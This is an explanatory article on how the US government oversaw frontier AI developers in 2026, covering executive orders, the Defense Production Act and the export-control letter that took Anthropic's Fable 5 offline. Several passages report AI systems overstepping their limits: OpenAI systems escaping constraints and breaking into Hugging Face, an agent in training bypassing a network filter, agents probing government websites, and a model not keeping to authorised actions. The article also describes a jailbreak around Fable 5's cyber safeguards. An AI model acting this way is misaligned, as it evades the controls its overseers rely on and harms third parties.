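# AI as a National Priority and Government Oversight of Private AI Companies

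## What it means to make AI a national priority

A government makes a technology a national priority by officially designating it as important to the nation. Governments did this for atomic energy, supersonic airliners and vaccines before they did it for artificial intelligence (AI). The designation may be only a statement of policy, or it may trigger powers, duties and exemptions set out in a statute. For AI, it mainly affects the frontier developers, the few private companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It is not obvious whether the designation makes these companies easier or harder for a government to inspect, regulate, delay or stop.

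The United States in the autumn of 2026 shows the difficulty, because its government treated AI as a matter of national security while declining to acquire a power to stop it. In June President Trump issued a national security memorandum that opens by placing AI "among the most transformative technologies to national security" in the country's history, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). The same week he signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine their strongest models before release. Developers may refuse, and the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In July OpenAI's systems escaped their constraints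 and broke into Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing models. In October Trump put his intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, in charge of a White House task force on AI. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," according to the Khaleej Times article *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026).

The order disclaims new authority, but the disclaimer applies to only one section, and a later clause preserves whatever authority Congress has already given the agencies. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used some of that existing authority, and two of Anthropic's models went offline.

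### Declarations and legal designations

A declaration states policy without changing any company's rights or duties. A legal designation brings a technology, product or supplier under a statute's powers, exemptions or duties.

Executive Order 14434, of 29 September 2026, is a plain declaration in which Trump told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (2026), advised companies that the order changes no statute, imposes no obligation on private parties and has no penalty. The firm thought the order might matter later because it gives officials 60 days to draft a new legal definition. If Congress enacted that definition, laws that rely on the old term could start or stop applying to some products.

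One example of a legal designation is the letter that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent to Anthropic on 12 June 2026. Lutnick relied on export control law, under which a company needs government permission to send certain technologies abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, he required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and he threatened civil and criminal penalties. He gave no reason, but Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards. The letter's terms allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*, Anthropic said that in practice it had to switch them off for every customer to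 comply, and it did so the same night.

The formality of a government act is a poor guide to its legal effect. Executive Order 14409 creates a category called the "covered frontier model" and has the director of the National Security Agency use a classified test to decide which models belong in it. The designation places no legal duty on a model's developer. Lutnick's letter was an administrative notice to one company, but it stopped a product that, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people.

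### Forms of leverage

Leverage is whatever a government can give, withhold, demand or forbid to change a company's conduct. A licence is the most direct form, because the company may not act without it. A designation can create a licence requirement where none existed, as the June letter did. It can also remove one, as when a government exempts data centres from permits to get them built faster.

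Some licensing may also happen without a law. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A White House official denied that the government approves or rejects releases and told CNBC that all cooperation is voluntary, as the Greek site reporter.gr reported in *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Conner (2026) calls the arrangement licensing in the title of *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. Whether it is licensing depends on what would happen to a company that refused. After June, a developer would presumably consider the possibility of another such letter when it answered a request.

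A government can use money and contracts as leverage over AI companies. In May 2026 the Department of War announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Designating AI a national priority can bring such purchases, as well as grants, and the government can attach conditions to them. It can also withdraw its business, as the Pentagon did when it named Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a finding Anthropic is fighting in court. This leverage is weaker than it looks against a company valued at more than $900 billion, as Anthropic was by June. A military that relies on a company's model also has a reason not to press that company too hard.

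Officials cannot judge a model they have not seen. Executive Order 14409 asks for up to 30 days of early access. An earlier draft asked for 90, but the administration dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, as Defense One reported in *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). Axios noted in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that the order does not require anyone to share information about new models. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warned of gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. A designation can give officials more information while leaving everyone else with less, because the results of classified tests are also classified.

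In the United States, the government's power to compel companies comes mainly from the Defense Production Act of 1950. The Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other customers, fund production and demand information. "National defence" can be read broadly: in February 2026, Trump issued an order to promote it by securing supplies of phosphorus and glyphosate-based weedkillers, as Ballotpedia records under *Executive Order*. The government can use its power to demand information for oversight, but Congress wrote the Act to get more out of companies, and it is poorly suited to making a company stop an activity.

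Liability works after the fact, through damages and prosecutions. In MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, Scott Kupor, the vice chair of the White House task force, pointed to existing product-liability law as part of the framework for holding developers to account. Designation can weaken liability, because Section 707 of the Defense Production Act shields a company from damages for acts that result from compliance with an order under the Act. Voluntary commitments may strengthen it. Six technology companies signed commitments on model controls and audits in September, and Arnold & Porter expects such commitments to shape, over time, what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

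Ownership gives a state the most control over a company. With enough shares, it can vote, appoint directors and replace the management. It also profits from the company's growth, so halting the company's work costs the treasury money.

### Two opposed predictions

One view holds that priority status weakens oversight. Officials who fear losing a race see every month of delay as a loss to the country. Agencies ordered to make an industry succeed become its advocates, and this danger is built into any agency with a dual mandate (a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety). Secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the work, and exemptions remove rules that ordinary businesses must follow.

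Events in late 2026 lend this view some support. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that staff at the federal centre for AI testing, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (The National Law Review) describes a Justice Department task force that coordinates AI prosecutions and advises on proposals to promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News) reports that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August and kept it from the public. In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models it covers. Outsiders would therefore struggle to find out if anyone had let a dangerous model through, though none of this proves that anyone did.

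The opposite view holds that priority status strengthens oversight. A government that considers AI strategic wants to see the models early. Developers want things only the state can supply, such as classified intelligence about threats to their systems. Security law also contains emergency powers that few ordinary regulators have. The best evidence is the commitments Lutnick obtained from Anthropic with his letter. He withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, after the company had agreed to look for and address security risks in the two models, work with the government on protocols for future releases and report malicious activity, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

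Critics of the letter mostly accepted that a government should be able to block a model. Anthropic said so itself, and asked for a statutory process that was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted such decisions to be free of "impulse and political favoritism". These safeguards seem right, because an official who doesn't have to give reasons can block a dangerous model, but can also block a safe one or allow a dangerous one because he likes the company that made it.

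Both predictions could therefore be true of the same government, with published rules and independent agencies losing influence while a few senior officials gain discretion. That is a fair description of Washington between June and November 2026. But this evidence covers only half a year in one country, and nobody knows how officials would have treated the same models if they had seen AI as an ordinary industry.

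### Securitisation and the race argument

Securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), offers one explanation of why one label can pull in both directions. As Guo and Zhang (2026) summarise it in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, security is a status rather than an objective condition, and an issue acquires it when somebody successfully presents it as an existential threat that calls for extraordinary measures. A person with authority first claims that something valuable, such as the state, faces a threat to its survival. The relevant audience must accept this claim before the speaker can set aside rules that would otherwise apply. The theory does not address whether the threat is real, and its founders generally preferred to see issues return to ordinary politics.

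With AI, the extraordinary measure depends largely on what the speaker names as the threat. If the threat is the model, the measure is a control on the company, as in Lutnick's letter. If the threat is a rival country that might get ahead in AI, the company becomes part of the nation's defence and the measure is to free it from controls. Federal officials made both claims in 2026. The government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes the country as "in a race to achieve global dominance".

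The race argument has the same three premises whichever countries are involved: rivals will not stop if we stop, rules slow us down, and a lead lasts long enough to be worth having. The conclusion is that a rule reduces security more than it increases it. Kupor stated the first premise when he said that "there is no magical kill switch" that would halt other countries too. Clayton added that being first puts a country in a better position to deal with whatever risks remain.

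Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about this reasoning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of race rhetoric, and argued that the pressure to race could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and could raise the risk of conflict. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites them and makes the related argument that appeals to national security accompany weaker risk thresholds for AI.

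Abiri (2025) gives the fullest reply in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepting the goal of national security but disputing the premises. He argues that leads do not last, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months. He also argues that rules do not slow innovation much, and that speed without safeguards does not make a country safer because dangerous capabilities spread to its adversaries as well. He documents how companies use the national security argument. In submissions to the US government in 2025, OpenAI argued that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to displace state laws on frontier models.

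Abiri's case is uneven. The company submissions are good evidence that firms make the race argument but weaker evidence that it works. By his own account, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. A believer in the race could also reply that a short lead is a reason to hurry. Abiri finds a comparable dynamic in China, and notes that in 2023 Beijing dropped blanket advance licensing from its draft rules for generative AI. But Beijing kept mandatory algorithm filings and security assessments. China's leaders spoke of AI as a contest between great powers and still bound their companies by law, which is not what one would expect from the simple version of the race argument.

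### What the policy texts show

Guo and Zhang tested empirically what follows securitisation. They collected official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China for 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms appear in the same 15-word window as "safety" more often than chance would predict. On their scale, where a higher score means a closer association, the top term was "health" (0.517) in the EU texts, "robustness" (0.383) in the US texts and "stability" (0.242) in the Chinese texts, which use one word for both safety and security. They conclude that the three governments share a vocabulary but that the EU regulates AI as a product to certify, the US as a system to make reliable, and China as a service that must not disturb social order.

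The European result looks solid because "health" appears in 975 windows. The American result does not look solid, since "robustness" appears in only 15 windows, about as many as a single use of the word produces when a 15-word window slides past it. The US texts also include a 2023 executive order that Trump rescinded in January 2025. More fundamentally, as the authors acknowledge, policy texts are not enforcement. Their results fit the idea that existing institutions shape what a security label does, but cannot show whether the label makes a company easier or harder to stop.

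### Four questions for every case

For that one needs cases in which somebody tried to stop a priority project, or could have. Four questions make such cases comparable:

- Who could say stop? The answer has to be a particular official, agency, legislature or court, because "the government" usually contains people who want opposite things.
- Under which law? A statute that Congress or a parliament wrote for the purpose tends to come with procedures and limits. A borrowed one may have neither.
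- Who could overrule them? A regulator's refusal means little if a minister can reverse it the next day.
- What happened? Some powers exist for decades without use, and companies sometimes stop when nobody has ordered them to.

In the case of the June letter, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had the authority to order a halt. He acted under export control law, citing provisions on civilian technology that a foreign military's intelligence services might use. He later reversed the decision himself, after talks with Anthropic. Mythos 5 returned to some "trusted" American organisations after two weeks, and the company began to restore general access on 1 July.

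## United States federal policy: from a reporting duty to voluntary review, 2023–2026

Lutnick had to rely on export control law in June 2026 because no federal statute sets out who may stop the release of an AI model. From October 2023, an order that President Biden based on the Defense Production Act required frontier developers to tell the government about their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and in 2026 his administration set up a voluntary review. Neither the order nor the review gave any official the power to halt a model.

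### The Defense Production Act, title by title

Congress passed the Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began, so that the president could turn civilian industry towards military supply. Four of its seven titles have lapsed. They covered requisitioning property, controlling prices and wages, settling labour disputes and restricting credit.

Under Title I, which is still in force, the president can make a company fill a defence contract before its other orders and can decide where materials, services and facilities go. An official who wanted to slow an AI project might try to use this allocation power to redirect chips or computing capacity to someone else. The Act makes this hard in the civilian market, because the president must first find that a material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting normal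 trade.

Title III is about money. It allows loans, loan guarantees, grants and purchase commitments to build up domestic production.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act contains the definitions and most of the provisions for carrying out the Act. Section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Section 708 gives competing companies some protection from antitrust law when they make agreements at the government's request. Section 721, the Act's clearest power to forbid something, lets the president block a foreign purchase of an American company, but it does not cover an American company's own research.

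The Act's definition of "national defense" makes these powers much wider than the name suggests. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, and "any directly related activity". A lawyer could easily argue that this list includes AI, but safety regulation is harder to justify under a statute about supply. When the Pentagon threatened in early 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, it wanted to get more from the company's models rather than to limit them.

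The Act lapses unless Congress renews it. The 2018 renewal ran to 30 September 2025. Trump's phosphorus order of February 2026 relied on Title I, so the main powers were evidently in force then, but this does not prove that they were still in force in November. A lapse would not end the liability shield in Section 707 or the foreign investment power in Section 721, which are permanent. The information power is not permanent, although Section 705 provides for its use while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards.

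### The 2023 reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, and its entry in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, lists the government as its main target. Section 4.2 was the exception, using the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping people make biological weapons or by evading human control.

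A company had to describe its training plans and the physical and digital security around them, and share the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do harm. It also had to report who owned and held the model's weights and how it protected them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they are enough to run a copy of it.

Until Commerce wrote a better technical definition, the order used computing power as the trigger:

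- A training run counted if it used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data.
- A computing cluster counted if it sat in one data centre, had network links of more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Its owner had to report its location and total power.

A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its full theoretical speed, would take 10^6 seconds, or about twelve days, to complete a training run at the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real clusters run well below their theoretical speed, so a month is more realistic. The rule therefore covered anyone who could produce a frontier model within weeks, as well as those already doing so.

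In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls at the Commerce Department, proposed a permanent version of the reporting duty. Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any covered training run or cluster planned for the next six months, and would then have had 30 days to answer its questions. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for training runs and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the network speed threshold for clusters to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau estimated that no more than fifteen companies would have had to report.

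Opponents objected most to the legal basis. Section 705 allows demands for information that the president needs to administer the Act, and they doubted that monitoring the safety of a commercial product was part of administering a statute about production. The bureau could answer that it had long used the same section to survey industries on which the military depends, and that a government cannot plan for AI in defence without knowing who can build it. No court ruled on the question before the order was revoked. The bureau probably had the better argument on questions about capacity and security, but a weaker one for demanding test results on models that the government had no plans to buy.

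Critics also objected on technical grounds that computing power is a rough measure of danger. This objection became stronger in December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with some of the best American ones. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens (fragments of text). At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, one thirtieth of the threshold. A fixed threshold would have needed regular revision, but Biden's order had provided for that, and regulators have few other measures they can apply before a model exists.

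The 2024 Republican platform called the order dangerous and a hindrance to innovation. This was strong criticism for a rule that fewer than twenty companies would have met by filling in forms. Section 4.2 did not let officials block a training run or delay a release, so the government would have needed another law to act on any concerns raised by the reports.

### Repeal and promotion, 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service records, and the proposed reporting rule, which depended on Biden's order, lapsed. Three days later he signed another order telling agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

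A less noticed repeal followed in May, when the Commerce Department dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days, adding the weights of some advanced models to the list of goods and technologies that need an export licence. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce dropped it on the ground that it "stifled American innovation". The repeal mattered a year later, when officials had neither a register of large training runs nor a published category in which to place a model that worried them.

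The AI Action Plan of July 2025 set out what the administration wanted instead. Its more than ninety proposed federal actions fell into three groups, which aimed to speed up innovation, build data centres and power supply, and spread American AI abroad. The plan also gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the job of evaluating frontier systems for national security risks in partnership with their developers. But the plan was only a declaration of policy, and it gave CAISI no power to require developers to hand over a model.

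Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, while the technology industry was waiting instead for an order against state AI laws, as Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* noted. The order, in the Federal Register (2025), describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". It directs the Energy Department to join federal supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform, where researchers can train scientific models and use AI agents to test hypotheses. The White House presented it as a way to speed up discovery by uniting the national laboratories, scientists and data.

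Comparing the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project is misleading about government control. In the 1940s the government owned the bomb programme's plants and decided what they made. Under the Genesis Mission it owns the laboratories and the data, while private companies hold the strongest general-purpose models. The Energy Department can set terms for a company that wants to work on its platform, but the order gives it no authority over what that company trains elsewhere.

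### The order of June 2026

By the spring of 2026 some officials wanted to examine frontier models before release, and a few had publicly likened the idea to an "FDA for AI", after the US medicines regulator. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House invited executives to the ceremony, then cancelled it after a night of pressure from Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to the American lead over China.

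The president signed the order on 2 June. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text was almost the same as a draft Politico had published on 22 May. The main concession was the shorter period of access. It is odd that critics put so much effort into fighting an order that no company has to comply with, unless they thought it would not stay voluntary.

The text in the Federal Register describes a process in four steps.

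Officials first build a classified benchmark that tests how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA lead this work, and they may share results with developers "as appropriate".

The NSA's director then sets the threshold and decides which models are "covered frontier models". He must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and CISA, among others, but none of them has a veto. A developer can ask for a decision while it is still building the model.

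If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of power grids or banks. The public launch may be much later. The order calls for protecting trade secrets and limiting how officials use what they see.

In the last step, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, so that defenders can use the model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. A separate clearinghouse under the Treasury coordinates the repairs.

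Officials don't have to issue a finding at the end of the 30 days, and if they find something alarming, the order gives them no way to extend the period or impose conditions. Section 3 also says these provisions can't be read as authority to require a licence. The White House described the purpose as strengthening cybersecurity while keeping the United States the global leader in AI innovation, and the process suits that purpose better than it would suit regulation.

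The new review improves on the 2023 reporting duty by letting officials use the model itself instead of only reading a company's report, but it is weaker in most other respects. The 2023 duty was legally binding, began when a company planned a training run, and covered biological weapons and loss of control as well as cyber attacks. The Congressional Research Service sees the change as a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attack.

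It also found practical weaknesses. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse. Sensitive details of many companies' models would end up in federal systems, making those systems a target for spies. Companies that take part may face more probing questions about their training data and test results than those that stay out, which could discourage them from taking part. The government also already had some access, because under earlier agreements Anthropic and OpenAI let the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent body, see major new models before and after release.

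Senator Bernie Sanders said that the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", according to Lennett. By contrast, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, spoke of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to control how companies develop AI. Sanders was right about the order's text, but events ten days later made Thierer's warning more credible.

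### Why Claude Fable 5 went offline for 18 days

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had some of the safeguards removed and went to a restricted group of users. The order's review process, due by 1 August, did not exist yet. However, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.

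The trouble came from a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) says the researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They used it to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit one.

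The administration and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was, and Rozenshtein (2026) sets out both accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to Sacks, the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable, and the administration imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and repair its flaws, and that it found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic added that other public models could find them without any jailbreak.

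If Sacks is right about the sequence, a developer declined a voluntary request and received a compulsory one within days. This bears directly on the June order, despite its disclaimer about licensing, because other developers will have noticed what happened.

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается*. The licence requirement covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably identify them among its users. It therefore complied with a worldwide shutdown, though the order explicitly required only part of it. Officials almost certainly expected this outcome.

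It is much less clear whether Lutnick had the authority he claimed. He used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce privately tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

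The Harvard Law Review essay finds the letter's legal basis weak. One regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter covered every foreign national. He also cited a statutory provision on interim controls for emerging technology essential to national security. That provision fits better, but it does not settle the harder question of whether a person who types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer has received an export.

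Under the regulations, "releasing" controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export. A user of Fable 5 never sees the weights, the design or the source code. Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that potential access alone does not count as a release. The government's strongest counterargument is that a rival could distill the model by asking it a vast number of questions and training its own model on the answers. But the regulations don't treat handing over a finished program as a release of its source code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the code from the program.

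Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more open to the government's case. He thought some of a model's answers, such as instructions for a cyber attack, might count as controlled technology, but he doubted that this could justify a ban on all foreign use. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, a step that would probably have been unnecessary if existing law already covered it.

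The essay's argument about release seems the stronger one, but even if correct, it would not have brought Fable 5 back online. Congress exempted export control decisions from most of the review that courts apply to other agencies. One company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, but Lutnick lifted the control a week later, well before a court could be expected to rule.

During the shutdown, Anthropic worked with Commerce and CAISI. According to The Tech Portal, the company left the model unchanged and added a classifier, a separate AI filter that detects the reported jailbreak and sends such requests to an older model. Anthropic says this blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of tests. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. That standard for a product's return is too vague for any company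 to prepare for.

The episode proved that the federal government can take a frontier model off the market within hours. Its choice of model is open to question, because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though, by Anthropic's account, it could find the same vulnerabilities. DW reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not its only concern. But Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon made the choice look personal, and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, encouraged that impression by publicly celebrating the letter.

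The repeals of 2025 had also left Lutnick with poor legal tools. The repealed rule on model weights would have given him a published category for controlling the weights themselves, though not for controlling answers sent over the internet. The repeals removed the procedure and warning that companies would have had, but officials could still stop a model if they were willing to stretch an older law.

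### A new name, an accord and three inquiries

The administration's next round of measures came after OpenAI's systems broke into Hugging Face. On 29 September, Trump had lunch at the White House with nearly two dozen technology leaders to discuss the risks of AI. A few hours later he signed Executive Order 14434, on the term "Super Intelligence". Under the order, the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old term (full text in Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*).

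The order defines "Super Intelligence" exactly as federal law already defines "artificial intelligence", so a spam filter that counted as AI also counts as Super Intelligence. Trump explained the change by saying that the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful," according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The White House said that the name conveys what the systems can really do. The Hindustan Times saw the change as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation, and cited a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent preferred stricter guardrails for AI.

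The proposed legal definition, due by 28 November, is the practical part. Trump's science adviser must consider whether it should modify or replace the existing definition. A definition limited to the most capable systems could one day give Congress a clearly defined group to regulate.

Companies signed a separate accord on the same day, Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, they promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to watch over them, and Trump said he would appoint somebody to oversee the arrangement. He called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported. The accord has no legal force. An outside auditor might learn more about a company's habits than officials can in a 30-day review of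 one model, but the company's own board would still decide what to do after an unfavorable audit.

On 4 October 2026, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force led by Jay Clayton, who remains the country's intelligence chief (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). It has 120 days to report, or until early February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The task force can recommend a statute or an order but cannot withhold licences or impose fines, so for now its importance depends on Clayton's access to the president and to the agencies with those powers.

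An official at one of those agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and can sue over unfair or deceptive practices. If a developer had misled customers about its safeguards, the FTC could ask a judge to order the developer to stop. It would have a much weaker case against a developer that had described a dangerous model honestly.

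The Justice Department set up its own Super Intelligence Task Force in a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November. According to the National Law Review, it coordinates the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevents overlaps between them and recommends enforcement priorities. It also develops guidance on prosecutions and company compliance, incorporates the work of an earlier AI task force and is the main contact for Clayton's Force. The Associate Attorney General and another senior official lead the Justice Department's task force, which has members from the FBI and the National Security Division.

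The notice provision could matter most to an AI company under investigation. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open a case that involves AI, and again before they bring charges or agree a settlement. The memorandum doesn't appear to require the task force's approval. The National Law Review article still expects the arrangement to slow investigations, and notes that it gives defence lawyers another office to appeal to. Prosecutors may also hesitate to pursue a major developer because the task force advises on how to promote the industry. On the other hand, a local office with no AI expertise might bring a better case with central help. The task force has no public record of cases, so it isn't yet possible to tell which will happen.

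### The companies' own pauses

While the government was setting up task forces, companies stopped some of their own work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, part of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

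OpenAI went further in September, when it suspended training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. News reports differ on the reason. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which, according to Reuters, had not reliably kept to authorised actions in internal tests.

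OpenAI and Anthropic presented these pauses as their own decisions. The pauses went further than Lutnick's letter by covering training, since the letter applied only to access to finished models. But they were weaker in that each company decided what to pause and when it was safe to resume, and a competitor could continue in the meantime.

That problem prompted the companies' calls for slower development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that companies host outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the speed of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic immediately committed to hosting evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and made the same commitment, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Zuckerberg suggested that a general slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models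 over safety concerns. OpenAI had asked for mandatory national rules three days before Amodei's essay.

Such requests warrant caution because rules that established companies can afford may keep smaller rivals out, and a company risks little by calling for everyone to slow down if the call is unlikely to succeed. But the pauses delayed products at companies that depend on new releases, which makes the concern behind them easier to believe.

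Trump declined the offer. He said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on the day of the accord he vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Some of the regulated companies were asking for limits that the government refused to set. The government had stopped a model over a disputed jailbreak in June, but after OpenAI's systems broke into another company in July, no comparable order to OpenAI is publicly known. "Is informed" letters are confidential, so the government may have applied pressure that outsiders cannot see.

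### Does being first lower the risk?

Clayton's claim that the greater risk lies in not being first deserves serious consideration. The argument is that somebody will build the most capable systems, and whoever does will learn about their dangers earliest and have the best tools for defence. On this view, if the United States slows down, a rival takes that position and the danger remains.

The events of 2026 offer some support for this. Under the June order, banks and utilities can use a new model to repair their systems before attackers have anything as good, which works only if the defenders' model is ahead. Being first also gives a government jurisdiction. Lutnick could take Fable 5 offline because an American company ran it, but he would have had no such authority over a laboratory in Beijing.

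The evidence against Clayton is at least as strong. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic tested which other systems could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was among those that could. Anthropic ran the test itself, and it covered a narrow set of flaws. Still, the result fits Abiri's argument that leads are short, and defenders can do little with a lead once it is gone.

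The leader in AI is also the first to meet a new kind of failure. Systems from one of the most advanced American developers broke into Hugging Face, and this happened without any foreign rival catching up. Clayton's argument covers the danger that an adversary uses a powerful model against the United States, but it barely covers the danger of a model that its own developer cannot control. Speed makes that second danger worse if it leaves less time for testing.

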